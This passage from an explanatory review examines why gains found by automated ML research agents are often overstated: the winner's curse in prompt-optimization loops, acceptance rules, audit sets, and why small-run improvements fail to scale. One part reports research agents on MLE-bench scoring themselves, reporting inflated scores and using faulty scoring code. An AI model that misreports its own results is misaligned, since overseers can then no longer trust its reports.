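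The researchers then compressed each successful strategy into 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the selection set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original's performance. A 32-token summary can name an architecture and a learning rate, but it has little room for the quirks of thousands of examples. The researchers also gave other agents the selection examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. Of the 102 resulting checkpoints, 38 were badly overfitted, and none of those 38 passed a similar test with 128 tokens.

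However, a 5% margin allows a loss of 4.5 points at 90% accuracy, so the test can detect severe overfitting but not a false gain of half a point. The selection sets were also large, with at least 5,000 examples for every classification task. If two models disagree on a tenth of the examples, the chance variation in their accuracy difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 points on 5,000 examples and 7.9 points on 16.

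### Searching with a small selection set

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied the small end of this range. In their loop, a language model rewrites its own instruction (the text that precedes every question). In each generation, the model is given four of its mistakes and proposes four rewrites. The loop scores the rewrites on a selection set, which is the same in every generation. Under the greedy rule, the loop keeps the best rewrite if it scores higher than the current instruction.

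Their selection model adds one element to the derivation above. The measured gain of rewrite i is

measured gainᵢ = true gainᵢ + c + ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is the rewrite's own luck and c is an error that all four rewrites share, because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same questions. If that instruction happened to do badly on these questions, all four look too good. The shared error cancels when the rewrites are compared with one another, which leads to the shrinkage formula:

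expected true advantage = τ²/(τ² + σ_η²) × measured advantage

Both advantages are relative to the average of the generation's rewrites, and σ_η is the standard deviation of each rewrite's own luck.

Suppose τ is 6 points and σ_η is 8 points, which is plausible with 16 questions. The best of four rewrites then has an average measured advantage of 10.3 points, but only 3.7 points (36%) of that is real. With 256 questions, σ_η falls to 2 points and 90% of the measured advantage is real.

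Harmful proposals make the problem worse. A rewrite that lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise still beats the current instruction 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. In theory, the loop should therefore require more than a positive measured gain when proposals are harmful on average. If the proposals' true effects have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the rule with the largest expected gain in a single generation accepts a rewrite only when its measured gain exceeds −μσ²/τ². This threshold is zero only if the average proposal is neutral. With μ at −5 points, τ at 6 and σ at 8, it is 8.9 points.

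Most of the proposals were harmful. In exploratory runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

Hu and Tang wrote down the main study's hypotheses and tests before the first run. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were classifying questions into 50 types (TREC), classifying bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop ran for 20 generations, with eight seeds per condition. The table shows the greedy loops' results in percentage points. The excess is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

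| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). The scores were also most misleading on Banking77, where the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

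A small selection set always made the reported score unreliable, but it did not always lead to worse instructions. Using more selection questions improved the instructions on TREC, but not detectably on GSM8K.

These two effects are easier to separate in results from GEPA, a prompt optimizer that another group developed. Hu and Tang ran it on newer Qwen models with a fixed budget of 1,000 scored answers. On TREC with 16 selection questions, GEPA's scores implied an improvement of 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2. With 256 questions, the implied and real improvements differed by at most 3 points, but the real one was still about 19. The larger set used up the budget faster, so GEPA made only about a tenth as many attempts to rewrite the instruction. The extra attempts with the smaller set made up for its less accurate scores.

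When GEPA started from an instruction it had already optimized, little real improvement was left to find. With 16 questions, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gain was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

These experiments changed prompts and did not retrain any model. The selection model's arithmetic also applies to training runs, but the error sizes will differ. When experiments are compared on a language model's loss, most of the winner's curse would come from variation between training seeds, because validation sets are large enough to add little noise.

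### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

If loops accept too many lucky changes, a stricter rule should help. In the same study, Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives. McNemar's test uses only the questions where just one of the old and new instructions leads to a correct answer, and accepts the new one if it does so on significantly more of them. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The pilot gate applies the selection model, with μ and τ estimated from earlier runs. The table shows real gains with 16 selection questions.

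| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Pilot gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. Averaged over the four rows, the pilot gate finished 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1, and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower. McNemar's test missed most of the available gain on TREC because it hardly ever accepted a change. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it accepted only one change across eight runs.

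For single decisions on fresh questions, the pilot gate beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision. The advantage may disappear in a whole run because reusing the selection set makes the greedy rule stricter. Once a lucky instruction becomes the current one, later rewrites have to beat its inflated score, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. This fits their finding that later accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 the model predicts for fresh questions, but they did not isolate the cause.

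A similar effect occurs in training runs if the agent stores the best loss so far and never measures that program again. Suppose it runs the baseline once and then tries 100 worthless changes. The first change beats the stored loss with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and so on, so the agent accepts about four. If it reran the current program before every comparison, it would accept about 50. But relying on the stored loss also makes the agent reject real improvements. By the end, the stored loss is about 2.5σ too good, so a change with a true gain of σ would beat it only about 8% of the time.

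*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about strict rules. PACE treats each decision as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and compares the old and new instructions question by question, ignoring questions both get right or both get wrong. The stake grows by half when the new instruction wins and halves when it loses. PACE accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the bets are fair, a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so a useless change gets through at most 5% of the time, even though PACE checks after every question.

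In one test, Shawn planted a harmful line in the instruction so that one large improvement was available to the loop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 selection questions, greedy acceptance made 3.4 changes per run, of which 42% failed to help on a separate set of 120 questions. PACE made only the one correct change. Both rules ended with the same gain of 57 points. In a second test with no large improvement available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, nearly all useless at the largest model size, and PACE made almost none. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance.

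The two studies differ mainly in what the loop could find. A 57-point gain passes any reasonable test, and refusing every change is the right policy when there is nothing to find. A strict rule does worse than greedy acceptance when the real gains are moderate and the selection set is small. Shawn saw a mild version of this with a smaller planted error, where greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. In Hu and Tang's exploratory TREC runs with 16 questions, a related betting rule accepted nothing in three runs, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. The loss of accuracy under greedy acceptance also appeared in their exploratory runs, but not in the pre-registered ones.

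PACE's 5% guarantee also applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so 100 useless candidates could still produce up to five false accepts. Shawn added a correction for the false discovery rate across the run, but at the strictest setting the loop missed the planted improvement. The guarantee doesn't cover the many loops that pick the best of several rewrites and then test it on the same questions.

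### Measuring the gain after the search

An agent can search greedily and still report its progress honestly if it measures the result on an audit set, a held-out set used only for the report. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the one reached after 19 generations on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the search used with 16 selection questions.

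| How the gain is estimated | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection scores | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| The same scores after shrinkage | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Audit set of 64 questions | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |

Shrinkage removed most of the average error without any new evaluations. But it corrected too much on some tasks and too little on others, because it can't remove the error that all the rewrites share. The audit doesn't have this bias, but its error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points. Resolving gains of a few points would take an audit of a few hundred questions. The audit set also has to be kept out of the search, because if an agent checks it after every change and stops when the score looks good, the audit set becomes a second selection set.

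Reporting is harder when the search ends with a shortlist instead of a single winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called SIREN. It freezes the shortlist and splits a separate pool of questions in half. It uses one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets, then scores the weighted mixture on the other half. It repeats this with ten random splits, averages the results, and calculates an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the scores.

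In tests on mathematics and law questions with eleven models, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above Zhang and colleagues' reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of that value on average. However, the reference is the expected score of SIREN's weighted mixture of candidates, and the weights are nearly equal. A candidate with 40% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 35%. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 point gap is therefore the difference between a good candidate and an average one.

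Another rule in the same comparison separates these two parts by picking the winner on one half of the question pool and scoring it on the other half. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's score on the full pool. This gap is a better estimate of how much reusing the selection questions inflated the scores, though it may still be slightly too high because picking on half the questions sometimes selects a worse candidate.

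### Overfitting or bad measurement?

Long searches sometimes end with worse programs than shorter ones, and researchers have disagreed about why. The main evidence comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle competitions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) used better search methods to raise the share of medal-winning runs on an easier version of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%. They also found that choosing each final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by another 9 to 13 percentage points. They took this gap as a sign that the agents had overfitted their validation data.

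Several of the same researchers later argued that the cause was noisy evaluation. In the earlier setup, each agent split its own data, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own score. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, replaced this with a fixed procedure. Before the search, they set aside 10% of the labeled data to guide it and another 10% to choose the final program. The agents never saw the labels of either part, and a separate program did all the scoring. On 30 competitions, with three runs each, the average percentile rank among the entries on the leaderboard was:

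| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden and consistent | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The new evaluation was ahead by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the paper's text gives the differences as 13.0 and 18.4. With self-scoring, the average fell by half a point over the two extra days of search. That is much smaller than the standard error of about 4 points, so the averages show no improvement and no clear deterioration.

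To check for overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared choosing the final program by its score on the data that had guided the search with choosing it by its score on the unseen 10%. Test results improved steadily under both methods, with a marginal difference between them. If the search had overfitted, the first method should have produced worse programs as time went on.

This is good evidence that the agents did not memorize the search data. It is weaker evidence that random noise caused the earlier trouble, because the new procedure fixed several problems at once. The procedure used the same data split for every program, so a bad program could no longer look good because it had an easy split. But it also stopped agents from reporting inflated scores and from using faulty scoring code. In one case, a bug had produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search.

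The gap that Toledo and colleagues measured is also hard to interpret because choosing the best of many programs by test score partly selects for luck on the test set. Even a search without any overfitting would therefore show some gap. With the hidden evaluation, a gap of about 4 percentile points remained after 24 hours, and some of that must be the winner's curse.

The results apply to searches of up to 72 hours with eight processors. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect true overfitting could still become a problem when agents have more compute. If it does, programs chosen on the unseen data should start to outperform those chosen on the search data.

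## Why do gains in small training runs shrink or vanish in large ones?

An agent that compares two programs on many seeds, tunes both fairly and confirms the winner on fresh data will know that the change helps a small model. But people usually want the change for a large model, which may respond differently no matter how many times the agent repeats the small run.

### Scaling laws that cross

A language model's loss falls fairly smoothly as its training compute grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this curve, often of the form

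L(C) = E + A × C^−α

Here C is the compute and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls.

Suppose the baseline's reducible loss is C^−0.05 and a new method's is 0.97 × C^−0.045, where C is the compute relative to the small run. At C = 1, the new method's loss is 3% lower. But its loss falls slightly more slowly as compute grows. The ratio of its loss to the baseline's is 0.97 × C^0.005, which reaches 1 at about C = 440, where the gain disappears.

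| Compute, relative to the small run | New method's reducible loss against the baseline's | Compute the baseline needs to match the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% lower | 1.84 times as much |
| 10 | 1.9% lower | 1.46 times |
| 100 | 0.7% lower | 1.16 times |
| 440 | equal | the same |
| 1,000 | 0.4% higher | 0.92 times |
| 10,000 | 1.6% higher | 0.73 times |

If parameters and data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the model's size. A method tested at 10 million parameters would then lose its advantage at about 210 million, and the last row would correspond to a model with a billion parameters.

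The last column changes so much because the exponents are small. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. So a modest gain in loss can look like a large speedup, and a modest error in loss can hide one.

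No number of runs at C = 1 would reveal the crossing. Suppose the small run's reducible loss is 1.7 and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.008. A hundred runs of each program would measure the 3% gain with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. Three runs of each program at the small size and three of each at ten times the compute would use a third as much compute in total, and would show the gain falling from 3.0% to 1.9%. That drop is only about two standard errors, but it is evidence about the trend, which runs at a single size can't provide.

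### Why a gain depends on size

One reason exponents differ is that some methods make better use of scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared LSTMs with transformers, the architecture that replaced them in most language models. Their models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. So a small test can also understate a gain, and an agent that works only at small sizes might discard such an idea before its advantage became visible.

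Most of the other changes they tested behaved differently. When they undid four later improvements to the transformer at once, including its normalization and its way of encoding word positions, the loss was higher but fell at nearly the same rate. For changes like these, a small run gives a roughly correct estimate of the speedup. But the evidence comes from very small models, and the figure of 77 depends on the fitted curves continuing unchanged.

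In the same experiments, multiplying the separately measured gains between the LSTM and the modern transformer predicts a total speedup of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. Gains can overlap, so an agent that accepts many changes and multiplies the gains in its log would overstate the total, even at the size where it measured them.

Some gains shrink because the change provides something a large run gets anyway. Suppose a change gives the model knowledge that it would otherwise need a billion tokens to learn, and that the part of the loss due to limited data falls as D^−0.3, where D is the number of training tokens. The change would cut that part of the loss by 11% in a run with 2 billion tokens, but by only 0.15% in a run with 200 billion. A change that made every token 1.5 times as useful would cut it by 11% at any size, so the two changes would look identical in the small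 run. The same can happen with model capacity, since a trick that saves parameters helps less when the model has plenty.

The best settings can also change with scale. The best-known example is how to divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate (the "Chinchilla" rule, about 20 tokens per parameter). Later work found that the small size of the models partly explained the first result. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but that the difference in efficiency grows at larger sizes. They estimate that by 2023, switching to the Chinchilla rule was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute.

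Other gains disappear because they came from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. An optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and language models usually use AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many papers on new optimizers had used an AdamW baseline with settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast. Several of those papers had claimed a twofold speedup. If a researcher then compared such an optimizer with a well-tuned baseline in a large run, the gain would vanish, and the researcher might wrongly blame the size.

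A small run on one processor also leaves out some of the work of a large one, such as communication between machines. Ranganath notes that optimizers that process whole weight matrices can need extra communication, so a model may learn more per token but still take longer to train. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), SOAP, an optimizer of this type, slowed down the most as models grew.

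### Keeping the settings right with muP

When a model gets wider, its best learning rate usually changes, because the same learning rate changes a wider layer's output more. Each output of a layer is a sum of d terms, one for each input. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √d. A training step moves the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the resulting changes add up instead of canceling. With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, each weight moves by about the learning rate η, so the layer's output changes by about η × d.

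If an agent finds the best learning rate at a width of 256 and uses it at 2,048, each step changes the outputs about eight times as much as it did at 256. Training may become unstable, and the agent could conclude that the idea it is testing fails in large models when only the learning rate was wrong.

The Maximal Update Parametrization, or muP, sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at every width. For hidden layers under Adam, the learning rate is inversely proportional to width, so a rate of 0.004 at a width of 256 becomes 0.0005 at 2,048. Other optimizers need different rules. For example, Muon, a newer optimizer that works on whole matrices, uses a hidden-layer rate that depends on the ratio of the layer's outputs to its inputs, so the rate stays constant when both grow in proportion. Applying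 Adam's rule to Muon would make the rate too small and hurt Muon's performance more as the model grew.

With muP, researchers can tune hyperparameters on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. Qiu and colleagues tested this for several optimizers at widths from 128 to 4,096. The best learning rate changed less across widths than it did without muP, and reusing the smallest model's best rate gave a lower loss in the larger models.

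The transfer was not perfect. The theory behind muP is for width growing without limit over a fixed number of training steps, but large models also train for longer. For some matrix-based optimizers, the best learning rate still changed with width until Qiu and colleagues applied the optimizer to fixed-size blocks. muP also leaves weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) unchanged as width grows, but in their experiments the best value fell as 1/width. They warn that the learning rate may need a further correction when the width changes by more than a factor of ten, because an earlier and larger study found that muP set the rate too high.

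Even a perfect version of muP would remove only the errors that come from wrong hyperparameters. If a new method's loss has a worse scaling exponent, muP would not correct it.

### Choosing training data

The most thorough test of small experiments concerns the choice of training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) asked which of 25 text collections produces the best billion-parameter model. They trained models of 14 sizes on each collection, starting at 4 million parameters, with three seeds. This took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. Because they also trained the billion-parameter models, they could check every decision that the smaller ones would have led to.

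Their main measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs that small models rank in the same order as large ones:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order / all pairs

Results from models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the large models' compute, put about 80% of the pairs of collections in the right order on the average of ten benchmarks. Random guessing would get 50%. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order.

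How much those errors matter depends on which pairs are wrong. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the largest loss that a given level of agreement allows. For a choice among 25 options on one benchmark, even a single wrong pair rules out any guarantee, because one option could be far better than the rest and the wrong pair could rank another option above it.

The typical case is much better than the worst case. If the small and large scores both follow bell curves, a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. The collection that scores best at the small size then has, on average, 81% of the advantage over the average collection that the best one at the large size has. An agent can probably rely on small models to choose between very different datasets. It will often choose wrongly between two near-equal filters, but the mistake will usually matter little.

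Decision accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, small models predicted the ranking with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, decision accuracy rose above a trivial level only when the predictions came from unfinished versions of the large models themselves. Because small models solve almost no programming problems, Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, even when it would have answered something else. This measure raised decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks from a trivial level to about 80%. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, where the small models' rankings still barely predicted the large models' accuracy.

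Heineman and colleagues used the same models to find out what makes a benchmark predictable. They define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score, and compare it with the noise between checkpoints, divided by the same average. For example, if 25 models score between 30% and 36% with an average of 33%, the signal is 0.18. If checkpoints vary by half a percentage point, the noise is 0.015 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.

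Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated well. A benchmark can distinguish the options only if their scores differ enough relative to its noise. The ratio accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, so much of the disagreement between small and large models may be ordinary noise. Averaging scores over several checkpoints and dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark both improved the predictions.

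Researchers can't tell from the ratio whether two curves will cross, however. To predict that, they need to fit a scaling law for each collection using several model sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. They saw many curves cross but could not easily tell real crossings from noise. The high accuracy of the simple ranking suggests that crossings that change the decision were fairly uncommon, at least up to a billion parameters.

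### Comparing optimizers

Results for optimizers are less settled. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings separately, changing one at a time until no change noticeably improved the loss. To calculate a speedup, they fitted AdamW's loss as a function of the amount of data and estimated how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss.

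No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup of the best ones, including Muon and SOAP, fell from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.3 at the next sizes and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, the lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores, which averaged 67.0% for Muon and 67.2% for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, which would reverse their ranking.

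Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with nearly the same model shapes and reached a different conclusion. With muP and a weight decay proportional to 1/width, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (an older matrix-based optimizer) stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the speedup quickly disappeared. When they scaled both as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1.

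Wen and colleagues' largest Muon models may have had poor settings. They chose the settings at 1.2 billion parameters by extrapolation, and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. But poor settings don't easily explain the drop in speedup from 1.4 to 1.3 among the smaller models, because they tuned those models directly. The two groups also used different data and batch sizes (the amount of text processed per step). By the rule that 2% of the loss corresponds to 40% of the compute, the difference between a speedup of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is only about 1.2% of the loss, so fairly small differences in setup could produce it.

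According to both papers, Moonshot trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, far above the predicted crossing at 7 billion parameters. This shows that Muon works at that size, but not that it beats AdamW there.

A training run can be small in batch size or amount of data as well as in number of parameters. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient beat AdamW in small models when the batches were large, but lost this advantage in a model with 720 million parameters. Two variants of Adam did best there, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference between this ranking and their own to batch size. They also found that Muon was best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but that SOAP and another matrix-based optimizer overtook it at eight times.

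The length of the run matters too. The learning rate usually falls in the final part of training, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross during that period, sometimes more than once. An agent that stops a run halfway may therefore pick the wrong optimizer. But Magnusson and colleagues found that, for choosing training data, unfinished runs led to decisions as good as those from finished runs that used the same compute.

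### Changing the architecture

Many proposed improvements to the transformer fail before anyone scales them up. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of them in one shared codebase, on a model with about 220 million parameters, and most did not improve results. The researchers suggested that the modifications might depend on details of the original code or tasks, so model size isn't always the reason a gain fails to carry over.

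In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, all with the same settings, and compared their average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Of these two, Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization layers, raised it by 0.7.

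Even these two results are weaker than they look, because the test treated a standard deviation estimated from three baseline runs as if it were exact. A t-test with three seeds of Softpick gave p = 0.005, which would not be significant after correcting for 19 tests.

Zhao and colleagues then trained 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm's training broke down with all three seeds, always in the same part of the run. The likely cause is a known problem with where it places the normalization layers, which makes the numbers inside the network vary more as layers are added. The larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one, which trained normally. A lower learning rate might have prevented the failures, but the researchers did not tune any method separately.

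Runs with two other changes also broke down before finishing. Among the changes that finished, all seven that had helped at the smaller size also helped at the larger size, and two that had done badly did badly again. The ranking of the seven changed a great deal. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27. With only seven methods and one run each at the larger size, that correlation can't be distinguished from zero, and the differences at the smaller size were already close to the noise. All seven gains at the larger size are also measured against a single baseline run, which may have been unlucky.

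An agent could reasonably use a model of this size to decide whether a change helps, but not which of several helpful changes is best. However, the larger model was only 2.5 times the size of the smaller one, and a five-minute training run has to be used to predict results across a much larger gap in scale.

### Can very small models give the right answer?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models below about 100 million parameters are reliable enough for scaling laws, but that people don't tune them enough. Some other researchers have concluded from problems like these that such models are too unreliable. Lourie's team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million.

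The amount of tuning made the largest difference. For each size, they sampled random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best results:

| Combinations tried per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Not visible; too much noise to fit |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate |

Other choices mattered less for whether a law appeared. Six ways of counting a model's parameters all gave reasonable results. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared prediction error by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it.

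Small models need so much tuning because few combinations suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four tries would give about a 28% chance of at least one such result for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. If researchers put the same effort into tuning every size, the smallest models end up furthest from their best loss. The fitted curve is then too steep and predicts more improvement from scale than will occur.

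Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many hyperparameters effectively matter near the best setting, and found that the number falls to about one as models grow. In their analysis, the remaining error after M random tries shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is this effective number. Ten times as many tries reduce the error by a factor of about 3 if γ is 4, and by a factor of 100 if γ is 1. They therefore recommend a very thorough search in small models and a light one in large models.

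The search is practical because small models need little compute. Training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes would take about a third of the compute of the large run. People rarely have the patience for a thousand runs, but an agent could do them without supervision. An agent that tries each idea once, with settings inherited from the baseline, does even less tuning than the first row of the table shows.

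As a test, Lourie and colleagues asked whether a transformer's normalization layers should come before each block ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Researchers had needed almost three years to settle on pre-norm, which is now standard. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, even though they gave it about four times as many tries at the two smaller sizes. Pre-norm also scaled better across the sizes they tested. These results match the accepted answer, but the team knew that answer in advance, whereas an agent testing a new idea would not know the right answer beforehand.

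The predicted winner depended on how the curves were fitted. When each design had its own irreducible loss, the curves crossed and post-norm won at sizes beyond those tested, but when the two designs shared one irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data.

Long extrapolations are unreliable because small runs say little about the irreducible loss. Consider these two laws, with C equal to 1 for a model of 4 million parameters:

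L₁ = 2.0 + 1.6 × C^−0.12

L₂ = 1.7 + 1.9 × C^−0.0965

Between 4 and 34 million parameters, they never differ by more than 0.008, which is about the variation between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured. At a billion parameters, they differ by 0.07. Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem when they fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, and their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

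The study's successful predictions went from 34 to 268 million parameters, about 60 times the compute. The two methods in this section's first example cross at 440 times the compute, so even a very careful study of this kind could miss the crossing. Adding a larger model size would help more than adding runs at the existing sizes.

The approach also assumes that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, so it can't be used to choose training data. Lourie and colleagues found that this assumption held for pre-norm and post-norm models trained on the same dataset, on the few simple tasks they checked. It failed in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the usual attention formula with one based on the sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. Another attention change raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered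 accuracy by 6 points. An agent that changes how attention works should therefore also test its models on actual tasks, at a size large enough to do some of them.

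## Have improvements found by research agents held up in larger models?

In 2026, at least three projects tested whether improvements that agents had found on small models also worked on larger ones, and two of them saw gains. Improvements from Karpathy's autoresearch shortened the training of a larger language model. An Anthropic study of alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, found gains in models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. In an earlier Anthropic study, a method that had worked well on a small model produced no detectable gain on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's commercial models.

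### Autoresearch and the time to reach GPT-2

In March 2026, Karpathy ran a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer language model for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept roughly 20, according to VentureBeat. With all of the kept changes, training a 24-layer model to GPT-2's level took 1.80 hours instead of 2.02.

Both models come from Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a small codebase for training language models on one machine. The user chooses the number of layers, and the code uses that number to set the width, learning rate, amount of data and other settings. A 12-layer model trains in about five minutes on eight H100 processors, and the 24-layer model takes about 24 times as long.

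These automatic settings probably helped the changes carry over to larger models, much as muP does for learning rates. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a batch size tuned for 12 layers was only half what a 26-layer model needed, and he added a formula that calculates the batch size from the depth.

A model counts as matching GPT-2 if it beats GPT-2's CORE score of 0.2565, which combines 22 benchmarks. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives these results for the 24-layer model:

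| | Old program | With the agent's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours |
| Training tokens per parameter | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Number of runs | 7 | 5 |
| Average CORE score | 0.2571 | 0.2690 |
| Validation loss (bits per byte) | 0.71854 | 0.71808 |

The old program's seven scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, and three of them missed the threshold. If the new program's scores vary as much, the averages differ by about four standard errors, so the changes together almost certainly helped, even though the new runs used 8% less data. The winner's curse from the 700 experiments doesn't inflate this gain, because it was measured in new runs at a model size where the agent had not searched.

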